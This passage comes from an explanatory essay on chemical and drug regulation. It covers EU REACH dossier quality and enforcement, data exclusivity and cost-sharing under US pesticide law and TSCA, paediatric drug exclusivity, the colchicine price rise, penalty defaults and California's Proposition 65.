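Chemicals with the largest volumes had the earliest deadlines. Some dangerous substances had to meet the 2010 deadline at lower volumes, including known carcinogens from one tonne a year. For existing chemicals in the lowest volume band, companies had to submit data only on physical properties, unless there were signs that the chemical might be hazardous.

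Companies that make the same chemical normally submit test results together and share the cost of the tests. One of them, the lead registrant, files the data with the others' agreement. A company can file its own data if sharing would cost too much or reveal commercial secrets, or if it disagrees with the lead registrant's choice of studies, but it must explain why.

The EU counts volumes per company, which helps small firms but leaves a gap. If twenty companies each make 9 tonnes of a chemical, 180 tonnes reach the market, but none of the companies has to submit more than the data required for the lowest volume band.

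### One substance from 5 to 500 tonnes

Suppose a company starts making a new paint additive at 5 tonnes a year. It measures properties such as vapour pressure and solubility, and tests for irritation and allergy. It also runs the Ames test, gives rats a single dose of the additive, and exposes water fleas and algae to it. Excluding the irritation and allergy tests, these studies cost about $128,000 at the prices on EPA's list, or roughly $26 for each kilogram made in the first year.

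When sales grow and production passes 10 tonnes, the company must add tests on mammalian cells and fish, a 28-day animal study and a screening test for effects on reproduction. It must also write a chemical safety report. If the additive is hazardous, the report must include estimates of people's exposure in each use and measures to control it.

At 100 tonnes, a company that lacks the 90-day study or the study of developing young must send ECHA a proposal for each missing test before ordering it. ECHA examines the proposals, partly to prevent needless animal tests. The company can go on selling in the meantime, so it can be on the market before it has data from the most expensive studies.

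Some of those plans took years to carry out. When German government scientists looked at high-tonnage dossiers in March 2014, more than three years after the first deadline, 196 still contained a proposal for a reproductive study. The scientists thought the companies had probably not finished those studies.

At 500 tonnes a year, a little above the American threshold for a high production volume chemical, the company is still in the same band and needs no further tests until it reaches 1,000 tonnes. The required tests on EPA's price list cost about $580,000 in total, or a little over $1 per kilogram of a year's output. The long-term environmental tests would add to this, but the cost per kilogram would still be far lower than at 5 tonnes.

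### Getting in and being checked later

ECHA first checks the registration for completeness, normally within three weeks, to confirm that the company has submitted every required item and paid the fee. Under Article 20, ECHA does not assess the quality or adequacy of the data at this stage. A company that hears nothing within the three weeks may start production. If something is missing, ECHA sets a deadline for supplying it. If the company misses that deadline, ECHA rejects the registration and keeps the fee.

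A dossier can therefore pass with a badly designed study, or a weak argument for skipping one, as long as every required field is filled in. ECHA examines the content only in a compliance check under Article 41, when it reads the studies and decides whether any waiver or estimate meets the rules. The law originally required it to check at least 5 percent of dossiers in each tonnage band. The EU raised this to 20 percent in 2019, and ECHA had met the new target by the end of 2023, according to JD Supra (2024).

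So REACH moved only part of the burden to companies. A company has to produce a dossier, but ECHA has to check whether it is adequate, one dossier at a time, while the chemical is on sale.

### How good the dossiers are

The best evidence on dossier quality comes from two German agencies, the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) and the German Environment Agency (UBA). In *REACH Compliance*, Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015) set out to screen 1,932 dossiers for existing chemicals made at 1,000 tonnes a year or more, and were able to screen 1,814. They did not single out dossiers that looked suspicious. For eight subjects, such as gene damage and toxicity to aquatic life, they used a fixed series of questions to check whether each dossier contained the required study.

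Of the dossiers checked, 58 percent failed on at least one subject, and one passed on all of them. Another 42 percent had no clear failure but included at least one entry that could not be judged by the method used, usually because the company had used data on a related chemical or had argued that it did not need the test.

These figures make the dossiers look worse than they were, because a dossier failed if it fell short on any one of the eight subjects. Springer and colleagues called this rule very conservative, and most of the failing dossiers fell short on only one or two subjects. But the screening also missed problems, because it did not examine the companies' arguments for leaving tests out. ECHA had officially checked the health data for 31 of the same substances, and its demands roughly matched the screening's findings.

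The agencies then examined many of the unsettled entries. By September 2018, an average of 32 percent of entries for the largest-volume chemicals had failed, 31 percent had passed, and the rest were still undecided (BfR 2018).

*REACH Compliance* (Oertel, Menz and colleagues, 2020) screened 2,053 dossiers for chemicals made at 100 to 1,000 tonnes and drew a random 500 for closer study. On average, 45 percent of the entries passed, 24 percent failed and 31 percent remained undecided. The failure rate was highest for toxicity to aquatic life, at 46 percent, so at least 46 percent of the dossiers had at least one failed entry. A pass is a fairly weak result, because the agencies checked whether a company's reasons for not testing met the formal rules, not whether they were scientifically sound.

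Companies relied on a waiver or substitute data for more than half of the entries in this band, and on accepted standard tests of the chemical itself for less than an eighth. Read-across from related chemicals was the most common substitute, as it had been in the American Challenge. About 61 percent of the read-across arguments met the formal rules and 17 percent did not.

In the high-tonnage group, only 5 percent of dossiers met the requirements on reproduction and development, which call for some of the most expensive studies. In four-fifths of those, the chemical already had an official hazard classification that made further tests unnecessary. This suggests that only about 1 percent of dossiers contained the full set of these studies. Companies may have wanted to avoid expensive tests that might reveal hazards, but the gaps could also result from the law, which allows animal testing only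 as a last resort.

Confusion may explain some failures too. The failure rate in the first study was highest for gene damage, at 28 percent, even though several of those tests are cheap. The results of earlier tests determine which further tests the rules require, and Springer and colleagues thought that companies might have misread those rules.

### Why ECHA's own failure rates are higher

ECHA's checks have usually produced worse results. *No Data, No Market?* (Romano 2019), a presentation for the European Environmental Bureau, a federation of campaign groups, collected the agency's figures for 2009 to 2017. Each year, between 50 and 92 percent of the dossiers checked failed. Dossiers from the first deadline failed 69 percent of 1,130 checks, according to *Target met for 5% compliance checks of the 2010 registration dossiers*.

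ECHA chose some of those 1,130 at random and others because something looked wrong, and it has since concentrated on dossiers that may have data gaps. This is a sensible use of its staff but a poor way to estimate how many dossiers are deficient overall. If 300 of 1,000 dossiers were deficient, and ECHA checked 200 that looked suspicious and found 160 of them deficient, the failure rate among checked dossiers would be 80 percent, although the true rate would be 30 percent.

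Britain, which has run its own copy of REACH since leaving the EU system, provides a rough comparison. By the end of 2025, its regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), had received 116 dossiers for chemicals new to the register and had checked 51 of them, according to HSE's *Information on evaluation activity in 2025*. It asked for more data on 11 of the 51, or 22 percent. However, 40 of the 51 were in the lowest tonnage band, which has the fewest data requirements. In the next band up, three of eight needed more data. The German studies are a better guide for high-volume chemicals, and they suggest that the true rate is high even without the selection effect.

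In 2025 ECHA carried out 214 compliance checks, covering nearly 1,200 registrations and 196 substances, according to CIRS's *ECHA Releases 2025 Annual Statistics on Chemical Evaluations* (2026). Product Safety Letter's *ECHA Faulted 208 for REACH Data in 2025* (2026) adds that the checks led to 208 requests for data. ECHA also assessed 241 replies to requests from that year and earlier, and judged about 70 percent of them sufficient. However, The National Law Review's *ECHA Updates Annual Evaluation Statistics and Recommendations to Registrants on Improving Dossiers* (2025) gives the same 208 and 241 for 2024, when ECHA did 313 checks, so one year's figures may have been reported for the other by mistake.

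Since 2009 ECHA has checked about 16,100 registrations, or 23.5 percent of the total. The number of substances checked is less clear. The cumulative figure was 3,200 in 2024 but 2,380 in 2025. A running total cannot fall, so the two figures must measure different things. The 2025 figure appears beside a statistic on substances registered before 2019 at more than 100 tonnes a year, and it may cover only those.

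Either way, 23.5 percent of registrations covers a smaller share of chemicals. When ECHA checks a joint submission, it counts the registration of every company that relies on it, so 214 checks could cover nearly 1,200 registrations. Companies had registered nearly 22,000 substances by the last deadline in May 2018, according to the European Environmental Bureau's *Chemical Evaluation report*. Even the higher count of 3,200 is about 15 percent of that, though the 22,000 probably include intermediates, whose registrations have little content to check.

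### What happens to a company with a bad dossier

If a compliance check finds a gap, ECHA sends the company a decision that lists the missing data and sets a deadline. After the deadline, ECHA reviews what the company has submitted. If the gap remains, ECHA notifies the member states, because national authorities enforce REACH and ECHA cannot issue fines. It did this in about 30 percent of the cases it followed up in 2024.

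The chemical normally stays on sale throughout. ECHA can reject an incomplete dossier at the start, but once it has issued a registration number, the regulation gives it no express power to withdraw the number for poor data. A national authority can stop a company's sales if national law allows it. In 2019 Romano was still asking for a bar on sales by companies that ignore ECHA's decisions. In 2020 the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, planned to have registration numbers revoked when dossiers did not comply.

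National penalties vary widely. In the Commission figures that Romano cites, administrative fines ranged from €1,000 to €2.5 million and maximum prison terms from three months to eight years. Italy and Romania had no penalty for breaching Article 5 itself. In 2013 inspectors visited 528 companies across Europe and found 75 breaking the rules, but mostly responded with written or verbal advice. A company that expects advice and a second chance has limited reason to pay for an expensive study before anyone asks for it.

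The bar on unregistered goods works better at the border, where officials can stop a shipment. The EU Chemicals Platform's *Enforcement Forum finds non-compliance in imported substances, mixtures and products* (2026) describes 2,603 targeted checks on imports. One in three of the substances checked in mixtures had no REACH registration. Inspectors had targeted likely offenders, so the rate for all imports is probably lower. Almost all the offending goods caught before customs release were either kept out or let in only after the importer had corrected the problem.

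### Benefits and costs

The main benefit of REACH is the amount of information it collects. In the twelve years after the EU adopted it, companies filed more than 90,000 dossiers on nearly 22,000 substances. EPA's test rules had covered a tiny fraction as many substances. This comparison overstates REACH's advantage, since many dossiers contain old studies and estimates, while EPA's rules mostly produced new tests. But even the deficient dossiers on high-tonnage substances usually contained far more data than a typical American notice for a new chemical.

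The data have also revealed hazards. HSE's review of N-butylbenzenesulphonamide, for example, found signs that it may harm fertility, and in 2025 the agency was preparing a proposal for a mandatory warning classification. According to CIRS's *ECHA Releases Five Year Operation Report on REACH and CLP Regulations* (2026), ECHA concluded that better data and systematic screening had sped up the identification of high-risk substances between 2021 and 2025.

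Poor dossiers hold this work back. In a 2018 review that Romano quotes, the Commission found that gaps in the data made it harder to identify the substances that most needed regulation. Only 25 percent of companies regularly reviewed their dossiers, and half of all updates came after a request from ECHA. According to SpecialChem's *ECHA report highlights shift toward substance evaluation under REACH and CLP* (2026), ECHA's 2026 report on the law again listed data quality and late updates among the main difficulties.

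The costs fall most heavily on small producers. In the example, the first set of tests costs about 22 times as much per kilogram at 5 tonnes as the much longer list does at 500 tonnes. Joint submission reduces the burden when several companies make the same chemical, but it doesn't help a small firm whose speciality product nobody else sells.

Some firms must have dropped chemicals instead of registering them, though how many is unclear. In 2001 the Commission expected about 30,000 existing substances to need registration, some 8,000 more than companies had registered by 2018. Withdrawals may explain part of the difference, but the early estimate could also have been too high. Not every withdrawal is a loss, since a company may drop a chemical because it expects tests to show harm. Without the tests, nobody can tell these chemicals from harmless ones whose sales were too low to cover the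 cost of their data.

The law also tries to limit animal testing. Companies have to share animal data and use other methods where they can, and HSE told companies to try the alternatives first in every request it made in 2025. Limiting animal tests conflicts with getting better data. The German agencies had the most trouble deciding whether a dossier complied when it relied on waivers and read-across, which have spared many animals from testing. If checks were stricter, companies would fill some of the data gaps with better arguments and others with more animal tests.

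### The abandoned revision

The Commission announced a revision of REACH in 2020, then postponed it several times. In 2025 it promised a targeted proposal by the end of the year. On 26 September its Regulatory Scrutiny Board, which reviews draft laws before publication, rejected the first version. In October Jessika Roswall, the environment commissioner, told national ministers there was no new timetable, according to Agence Europe's *Member States call on European Commission to review REACH regulation*.

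On 27 April 2026 Roswall told members of the European Parliament that the Commission would not issue the proposal. According to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026), she said that companies needed legal certainty and predictability and that this was the wrong time to reopen the law. A Commission spokesperson told C&I, in *EU REACH regulation*, that the Commission would keep working on simplifying REACH "via other means" and on enforcement, including at the borders.

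Nothing since then suggests that the plans have changed. In August The Brussels Times' *EU urged to tackle 'invisible' chemical risks with new regulatory factor* (2026), based on a release from a Commission news service, said that major changes to REACH were unlikely soon. At the end of 2026, the planned reform has therefore still not happened.

Britain, meanwhile, let companies carry over their old EU registrations with little information attached and keep selling many chemicals before supplying full data. In December 2025 the government confirmed plans to move the deadlines for that data from 2026, 2028 and 2030 to 2029, 2030 and 2031.

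The Food Packaging Forum's *REACH reform suspended* (2026) explains that the European Commission can still make smaller changes through comitology, a procedure in which it works with committees of national officials and does not need a new law. It can adjust the tests in the annexes this way. A general power to revoke registrations over poor data would almost certainly need a vote of the Parliament and the member states, and they have no proposal to vote on.

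## Exclusive rights and compensation for those who pay for tests

REACH makes companies that sell the same chemical share the cost of testing it. Without such a rule, each company has a reason to wait for another to pay (the free-rider problem), because a test result applies to the chemical no matter who makes it.

Suppose three companies make the same solvent, and a 90-day animal study of it costs $225,000, about the average price on EPA's list. The results would be worth $100,000 to each company, perhaps because large customers want to see them. Together the companies would gain $75,000, but a company that paid for the study alone would lose $125,000. If they split the bill equally, each pays $75,000 and gains $25,000. But a company that stays out while the others go ahead gets the full $100,000 benefit without paying. The other two would each pay $112,500 and lose $12,500, so they would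 probably not go ahead either.

### Data rights, patents and trade secrets

Lawmakers have two main ways to protect a company that pays for tests. For a limited time, data exclusivity bars competitors from relying on the company's data to obtain approval. Data compensation requires competitors to pay the company when they rely on its data. Both protections have value only if competitors need the data, so exclusive rights to data on an existing chemical would have been worth very little under the original TSCA.

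The owner of a patent on an invention, such as a new molecule, can stop rivals from selling it even if they run every test themselves. Under data exclusivity, a rival can still enter the market by repeating the studies, though the expense may keep it out. Data exclusivity can also cover new studies of an old substance that can no longer be patented.

A trade secret is information that gives a business an advantage over competitors who do not have it. The owner loses this protection by disclosing the information to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. Data exclusivity, however, can continue after publication, because a regulator can publish a toxicity study and still refuse to let a rival use it in an application. This rewards the company that paid for the study while letting the public read it.

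Some laws give companies that pay for tests neither exclusive rights nor compensation. Lee (1984) pointed out in the government's brief in a pesticide case that only the first company to sell a new food additive had to submit safety data. The data became public, and competitors could sell copies without getting approval themselves.

### Ten years of exclusive use and fifteen of compensation

American pesticide law combines the two data rights. The U.S. Code's *Registration of pesticides* sets out how they work:

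1. A company submits studies to register a pesticide with a new active ingredient. For ten years after EPA first registers it, no other applicant can rely on those studies without the company's written permission.
2. EPA can extend this period by up to three years if the company also registers the pesticide for minor uses, such as on small crops. Every three minor uses earn one year.
3. For 15 years after a company submits a study, an applicant who relies on it must offer to pay, unless the exclusive period still applies.
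4. If the two companies have not agreed on payment, or on a way to settle it, within 90 days of the offer, either can demand binding arbitration.
5. EPA does not delay the new registration while they argue about money. But it must deny or cancel the registration of an applicant who refuses to take part or to pay. A data owner who refuses to take part loses the right to payment.

The two periods overlap. If a company submits a study in January 2010 and EPA registers the pesticide in January 2012, the company has exclusive use until January 2022 and a right to compensation until January 2025. After that, anyone can rely on the study for free. EPA's *Pesticide Registration Manual* says that the agency takes no part in disputes over payment.

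The law addresses free riding more directly when EPA wants new data on a pesticide already on sale. EPA notifies every company that has registered the pesticide, and each has 90 days to show that it is arranging the tests or sharing their cost. EPA can suspend the registration of a company that does neither, so a company that waits for others to pay risks losing its sales of the pesticide.

### Monsanto and Union Carbide

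Congress adopted this system after an earlier one failed. A 1972 law let EPA use one company's data to assess a rival's product if the rival offered to pay, and EPA set the price when they disagreed. But the law exempted trade secrets, and companies argued that their toxicity data were trade secrets. Several courts agreed, and new registrations nearly stopped. In 1978 Congress removed health and safety data from the exemption, let the public see them, and introduced the ten-year exclusive period and binding arbitration.

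Monsanto, which had spent more than $23.6 million on such data, argued that the new law took its property without fair payment. A trial judge agreed, finding that the law gave competitors "a free ride at Monsanto's expense". In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court held that test data can be property, but that the company's rights depended on what the law had promised when it submitted them:

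- Before 22 October 1972, the law had promised nothing about secrecy or exclusive use, so EPA could use or disclose the data without taking Monsanto's property.
- From then until 30 September 1978, the law had promised to protect trade secrets. Breaking that promise could be a taking, and if arbitration did not pay Monsanto enough, it could sue the government for the rest.
- After that, Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for permission to sell.

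The decision leaves Congress wide freedom to set the terms for future data, as long as the terms serve a legitimate purpose and companies know them in advance. The court also noted that Monsanto had kept expanding its research and submitting data after 1978. Weaker secrecy evidently had not stopped the company from testing, probably because it could not sell new pesticides without the data.

Thirteen large pesticide companies then argued that only judges could settle disputes over payment. The court rejected this argument in *Thomas v. Union Carbide Agricultural Products Co.* (1985), calling arbitration a pragmatic way to spread the cost of learning about dangerous products. It did not decide whether the law was too vague about how arbitrators should calculate the payment.

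That vagueness can make disputes expensive. When PPG used data from Stauffer Chemical to register weedkillers, the arbitration took many months and produced 2,700 pages of transcript. Stauffer said the award was about $50 million too low, and PPG sued to have the award set aside. That $50 million was more than twice what Monsanto had spent on all the data in its case, so Stauffer was probably asking for a share of the data's market value as well as a share of the cost of testing.

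### Sharing the bill under TSCA and REACH

TSCA and REACH also require companies to share costs, but neither gives the company that ran the tests a long period of exclusive use of the data. Under section 4 of TSCA, companies that must test the same chemical can choose one of them to do the work. A company can ask EPA for an exemption if its tests would duplicate another's, but an exempted company has to reimburse those who paid for the testing.

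| | Pesticide law | TSCA section 4 | REACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long later users may have to pay | 15 years after submission | Usually 5 years after submission | 12 years after submission |
| Usual share if companies can't agree | No set formula | In proportion to production volume | Equal shares |
| Who settles a dispute | An arbitrator, with almost no appeal | EPA, after a hearing | ECHA decides on access to the data; national courts can enforce payment |

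REACH requires companies to make every effort to share costs in a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" way. A newcomer may object that the lead registrant wants a single price for the whole dossier and won't show what each study cost. Since 2016, EU rules have required companies to itemise costs and to list study costs separately from administrative ones. If the two sides still can't agree, ECHA assesses how hard each tried, and it can let a newcomer who negotiated properly use the data after paying a share. Companies may not repeat a study on vertebrate animals to avoid paying for an existing one.

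The choice of formula matters most to small producers. Suppose the three solvent companies make 600, 300 and 100 tonnes a year, and the law requires all of them to have the $225,000 study. If they share the cost in proportion to volume, they pay $135,000, $67,500 and $22,500, or $225 per tonne each. If they split it equally, each pays $75,000, which is $125 per tonne for the largest company and $750 per tonne for the smallest.

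If the two larger companies had already paid $112,500 each, the third could join later for $75,000, and each of the others would get $37,500 back. Waiting would only delay the third company's payment. Under REACH, a company also has to pay only for the data it needs. If the smallest company made 50 tonnes, it would not need a 90-day study and would owe nothing for it.

### Six extra months for studies in children

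Drug law offers a reward that can far exceed the cost of the tests. Historically, only about a quarter of drugs on the American market had enough data on children to support instructions for treating them. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) encouraged companies to supply more, but few new studies followed. In 1997 Congress offered companies six more months of protection from generic competition if they completed studies that the FDA requested. A company can decline, but the FDA can then seek a publicly funded study that earns the company nothing, according to Pharmaceutical Executive's *Kid Tested Government Approved*.

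FDA grants the six-month extension whether or not the drug proves safe and effective in children. *Pediatric Exclusivity Revenues for Cancer Drugs* (Sarpatwari, Bendicksen and colleagues, 2024) counts 254 drugs that earned it from 2002 to 2023. By early 2007 the programme had produced more than 300 studies and label changes for more than 115 products. Companies did not accept every offer. According to *Drug Development for Pediatric Populations*, FDA had issued 394 requests and granted exclusivity for 173 drugs by August 2010, though some of the requested studies may still have been under way.

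Of 59 drugs for which companies submitted studies from 2002 to 2004, 12 proved ineffective in children and 9 got new safety information on their labels. Companies might have avoided some of these studies if the FDA had rewarded only favorable results.

*Economic Return of Clinical Trials Performed Under the Pediatric Exclusivity Program* (Li, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2007) estimated what companies earned from nine of the 59 drugs, one from each of nine areas of medicine. It estimated the cost of the trials from study reports and industry price databases, then compared it with the after-tax profit from six more months of sales. The net result ranged from a loss of $8.9 million to a gain of $507.9 million, with a median gain of $134 million. Five of the nine drugs had annual sales above $1 billion, compared with 13 of all 59, so the typical gain across the 59 was probably much smaller.

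A later study covered 54 drugs that received extensions between 2007 and 2012, based on 141 trials with 20,240 children. *Do the Rewards of Pediatric Exclusivity Outweigh the Benefits?* (Brennan, 2018) reports that 29 of the drugs gained approval for a wider age range and three for a new use. The median net return was $176 million. The middle half of the 48 drugs with financial data earned between $47 million and $404 million, according to *The Use of Off-Label Medications in Newborn Infants Despite an Approved Alternative*.

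Sarpatwari and colleagues studied four cancer drugs tested through a publicly supported network of children's hospitals. The trials cost the manufacturers $156 million, including the cost of capital, and the extensions brought in an estimated $1.24 billion in revenue, some of it projected. The profit would be lower. Three of the four drugs gained no approved use in children. Eribulin brought in $42 million, close to the average cost of $39 million per drug, while ruxolitinib brought in $741 million.

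The reward varies so much because it depends on a drug's total sales, most of which may be to adults, rather than on what the study cost or how much it helped children. The researchers whose work Brennan describes suggest a fixed payment for each completed study, or direct public funding. A cruder option is to cut the extension to three months. Li and colleagues estimate that this would still leave a median gain of $64 million, but they warn that companies might stop testing drugs with small sales, such as some antibiotics.

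Congress has also required paediatric studies of many new drugs and new uses. *Extemporaneous Formulations for Pediatric Patients* reports that, of 768 products with new paediatric labelling from 2002 to 2019, 63 percent got it under the requirement alone, 21 percent under the reward alone and 16 percent under both. The reward still helped with drugs already on sale, for which FDA had less power to demand studies.

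### Colchicine

The main argument against exclusivity is that patients may pay far more for the data than the tests cost. Doctors had prescribed colchicine for gout for decades, although the FDA had never approved it on its own for that use. In 2009 the FDA approved a branded version, Colcrys, after its manufacturer ran a one-week trial with 185 participants. According to RheumNow's *Colchicine approval took huge toll CMS*, the company received three years of exclusivity for treating acute gout. The FDA ordered unapproved versions off the market in 2010.

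*Changes in Prescription Drug and Health Care Use Over 9 Years* (Ly, Giuriato and Song, 2023) tracked what happened next in insurance records covering 2.7 million patient-years. The average price of a colchicine prescription rose from $11.25 in 2009 to $190.49 in 2011. After adjustment for patients' age, health and other characteristics, use of the drug fell by 27 percent over the following decade, and emergency visits for gout rose by 40 percent.

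The study had no control group, so other trends may explain part of these changes. Patients also took more allopurinol, which helps prevent gout attacks, and this may have improved their care. But colchicine use fell by 17 percent in the first year, while the use of three comparison drugs barely changed, so the price rise was very probably a major cause of the initial fall.

The trial had some value, since it showed that a low dose worked about as well as the traditional high dose and caused fewer side effects. But a rheumatologist quoted by Ullman (2010), in *Depth of NDA Research Questioned*, counted 254 published clinical trials of colchicine and said that one more, with a few drug-interaction studies, did not justify the price. Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, spent $32.2 million on colchicine in 2017. At the old prices it would have spent $2.1 million,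 according to Healio's *Colchicine prices remain high despite introduction of generics* (2020). The difference would have paid for more than four typical trials of a drug's effectiveness in children, at the costs Li and colleagues estimated.

Much of the damage in the colchicine case came from removing competitors that were already on the market. The ten-year rule for pesticides covers new active ingredients, so it does not take an established product away from other companies. An exclusive right to sell an existing industrial chemical would do so, as it did with colchicine. When several companies already make a chemical, it is better to require all of them to share the cost of testing.

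### When a reward for data works

A company has to be able to earn the reward whatever its tests find. If it is rewarded only when its product passes, it has a reason to avoid tests that might find harm, or to design weak ones. But rewarding unfavourable results makes it more important to check the quality of studies, because a company could otherwise collect the reward for a useless one. FDA specifies the paediatric studies it wants before a company begins, including their number, size and design. A reward for chemical tests would need similar checks. ECHA's initial review of a dossier would not be enough, because it covers only completeness.

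Exclusive rights also encourage testing only if the protected market is valuable enough. The drug that lost money in the study by Li and colleagues treated bacterial infections and had annual sales of only about $28 million after discounts. Six more months of exclusivity are worth nothing to a company whose drug already has generic competitors. Many industrial chemicals have several makers and low profit margins, so exclusive rights would probably prompt few companies to test them.

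Even a well-designed reward may not persuade a company that fears the result more than the cost. In the earlier example of a possibly harmful chemical, the company would refuse even a free test, so refunding the cost would not be enough. The company would need a reward of more than 12, over six times the price of the test.

Rewards that depend on future sales also shrink when the result is bad. A company gains less from exclusive rights to a chemical that customers are abandoning, and fewer rivals will pay for data on a product they no longer want to sell. Li and colleagues did not count this risk. One drug in their sample, for depression and anxiety, failed to show a benefit in children and received a warning about suicidal thoughts and behaviour, but its maker still gained an estimated $242 million from the extension. By a rough calculation from their figures, that gain would have been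 cancelled if the drug's total sales had fallen permanently by about 9 percent.

A company probably risks less by testing a drug in children than by testing a chemical for toxicity, because a drug that fails in children can still sell to adults. Evidence that a solvent causes cancer could threaten every use of it and bring lawsuits over past exposure. A company that can keep selling the solvent untested is therefore unlikely to test it in return for part of the cost, or even for a few years of exclusive rights.

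## Adverse inferences and penalty defaults against firms that did not test

Lawmakers have also tried penalizing companies that have no test results, rather than rewarding those that test. In the earlier example, a penalty of more than 12 for selling an untested chemical would make testing the better choice.

### Rules that people want to escape

In 1989 the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner introduced the term "penalty default" in an article on contract law. Contracts rarely cover everything, and courts fill the gaps with default rules, which apply unless the parties agree otherwise. Most default rules are terms that the parties would probably have chosen. A penalty default is a term that at least one side would not want, so that side has a reason to speak up and bargain for a different one.

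Their main example was *Hadley v. Baxendale*, an 1854 English case. A carrier delivered a mill's replacement crankshaft late, and the miller sued for lost profits. The court refused to award them because the carrier had not known how much a delay would cost. Under this rule, a miller with a lot to lose has to tell the carrier beforehand, and the carrier can then take more care or charge more.

*Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen 2006) applies the idea to pollution and wildlife. A regulatory penalty default is a harsh rule that a company can escape by supplying information. The miller already knew about the mill, but a regulatory default can also make a company produce information that nobody has yet. REACH's ban on unregistered chemicals works in much this way.

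A penalty default works only if the people it covers expect it to be enforced. The US Endangered Species Act forbids landowners to destroy the habitat of protected animals, but since 1982 they have been able to avoid the ban by agreeing to a conservation plan with the government. For years few did, because plans were expensive and officials seldom enforced the ban. In the 1990s the Clinton administration used the ban more aggressively. Protecting the California gnatcatcher, a small songbird, threatened to stop building across much of southern California, and developers and local governments began to negotiate. By September 2001 there were more than 360 plans nationwide, covering 30 million acres. Some landowners thought the process looked like extortion, and Karkkainen concedes that the difference is slight.

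### Destroyed evidence and evidence nobody created

Courts have long penalised people who hide evidence. In *Armory v. Delamirie*, an English case of 1722, a chimney sweep's boy found a jewel and took it to a goldsmith, whose apprentice removed the stones. The goldsmith did not produce them at trial, so the judge told the jury to assume they were of the finest quality. This is called an adverse inference, and it makes sense because someone who hides or destroys evidence has probably seen it and expects it to hurt their case.

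The same reasoning doesn't work for a test that nobody ran, because the company doesn't know the result either. If testing is unprofitable for every manufacturer, those with harmless chemicals will skip it as readily as those with harmful ones. In that case, learning that a company did not test gives a court no more reason to think its chemical is harmful. The inference is stronger if the company had a warning and still did not test.

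A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve the records it has, but it usually has no duty to create new ones. Even for lost electronic records, American federal courts have since 2015 allowed an adverse inference only if the party that lost them meant to deprive its opponent of them. A rule against companies that never tested therefore needs another justification. It can be a penalty for breaching a duty to test, or a way to encourage testing, but neither purpose gives much basis for inferring what the test would have found.

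Courts have gone furthest in helping victims when a defendant broke a specific safety rule and this left the victims without evidence. Wagner describes a California case from 1970 in which a father and son drowned in a hotel pool. The hotel had no lifeguard, although a county inspector had warned it three times. The court ruled for the family even though nobody could say how the drownings happened.

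In *Elam v. Alcolac* (1988), neighbours of a Missouri chemical plant blamed their illnesses on eight years of toxic releases. Alcolac had agreed with the state to install monitors but never did, and for more than two years it ran an incinerator that the plant's managers considered a complete failure. The neighbours could not show which chemicals they had breathed or how much. The court accepted weaker proof because the company's conduct had made better proof impossible. Critics called the decision irrational, but Alcolac, unlike most manufacturers of untested chemicals, had a clear duty to measure its releases.

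Juries sometimes reach a similar result without a rule. In a 1991 case over the morning sickness drug Bendectin, a Texas jury awarded $3.75 million in compensation and $30 million in punitive damages on weak evidence of causation. Interviews with several jurors showed that they had confused the company's carelessness with proof that the drug caused the injury. They spent more time on the company's scientific misconduct than on any other evidence. The Texas Supreme Court threw out the award in 1997 because the evidence did not show causation. A penalty that depends on a jury's mood and may not survive an appeal gives a company little guidance on whether to test.

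### Proposition 65

California voters adopted a more predictable penalty in 1986 through Proposition 65. The law requires businesses with at least ten employees to warn people before exposing them to any chemical the state lists as causing cancer or reproductive harm. A violation can cost up to $2,500 a day, and both the state and private citizens can sue.

A business does not have to warn if it can show that the exposure is low enough. For a carcinogen, it must show that lifetime exposure would cause no more than one extra case of cancer in 100,000 people. For a reproductive toxin, exposure must be at least a thousand times below the level that has no observable effect. The business carries the burden of proof. In a case decided in 2001, a group sued dentists for not warning patients about mercury in fillings. It offered no evidence that the amount was harmful, but a California appeals court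 held that the dentists had to prove it was not.

Few businesses can do such a calculation, and a court might reject it. But the state can publish an exposure level for a chemical, and a business that stays below it is safe from lawsuits. Manufacturers therefore have a reason to help the regulator set these levels, including by sharing data. Karkkainen reports that California set nearly 300 levels, much faster and more cheaply than conventional regulators. Under TSCA, companies had more reason to withhold data or dispute the EPA's data.

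Manufacturers also avoided the warning by taking lead out of taps, ceramics, crystal glass and the foil caps on wine bottles. David Roe, who helped write both Proposition 65 and *Toxic Ignorance*, credits the law with an 85 percent fall in California's air emissions of carcinogens between 1988 and 1997, compared with 50 percent nationally. Other rules and public reporting of emissions may explain part of the difference. Cranor attributes the law's success partly to the burden of proof and partly to provisions that take effect without a regulator having to act. *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law* (2020) describes how other states use California's list and how the law makes companies ask suppliers what their materials contain.

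Proposition 65 is seriously limited as a way to fill data gaps, however, because it covers only chemicals that the state has already listed. It therefore produces more information about exposure and safe doses than about unknown hazards. The maker of an unlisted chemical still has a reason not to test it, because a bad result could put the chemical on the list.

A warning sign also costs far less than a risk assessment, so a business whose customers ignore signs can put one up without learning how risky its product is. The list has more than 900 chemicals, and Californians see so many warnings that they have trouble telling large risks from trivial ones. Marlow (2019) gives the example of coffee, which contains acrylamide, a listed carcinogen. In a lawsuit filed in 2010, a Los Angeles judge decided in 2018 that coffee needed a warning, although the FDA considered such a label misleading.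 California exempted coffee the following year. The constitutional right to free speech also limits which warnings the state can require. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit barred it from requiring warnings about the weedkiller glyphosate because scientists disagreed about whether it causes cancer.

### The tenfold margin for children

Regulators can also respond to missing data by lowering the permitted dose. They usually start with the highest dose that had no harmful effect in an animal study and divide it by 100. One factor of ten allows for the chance that people are more sensitive than animals, and the other allows for differences between people.

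The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 requires EPA to apply an extra tenfold safety factor when it sets limits for pesticides in food, to protect infants and children. EPA can use a smaller factor only if reliable data show that infants and children would still be safe. The table shows how this works for a pesticide that had no effect on adult animals at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day.

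| What the data show | No-effect dose (mg/kg a day) | Divide by | Limit (mg/kg a day) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reliable data on the young | 10 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| The young are no more sensitive than adults | 10 | 100 | 0.1 |
| The young are five times as sensitive | 2 | 100 | 0.02 |

For a child who weighs 15 kilograms, the limit is 0.15 milligrams a day without the data and 1.5 milligrams with reassuring data. A higher limit can let the manufacturer sell the pesticide for use on more crops, and those sales may be worth far more than the study costs.

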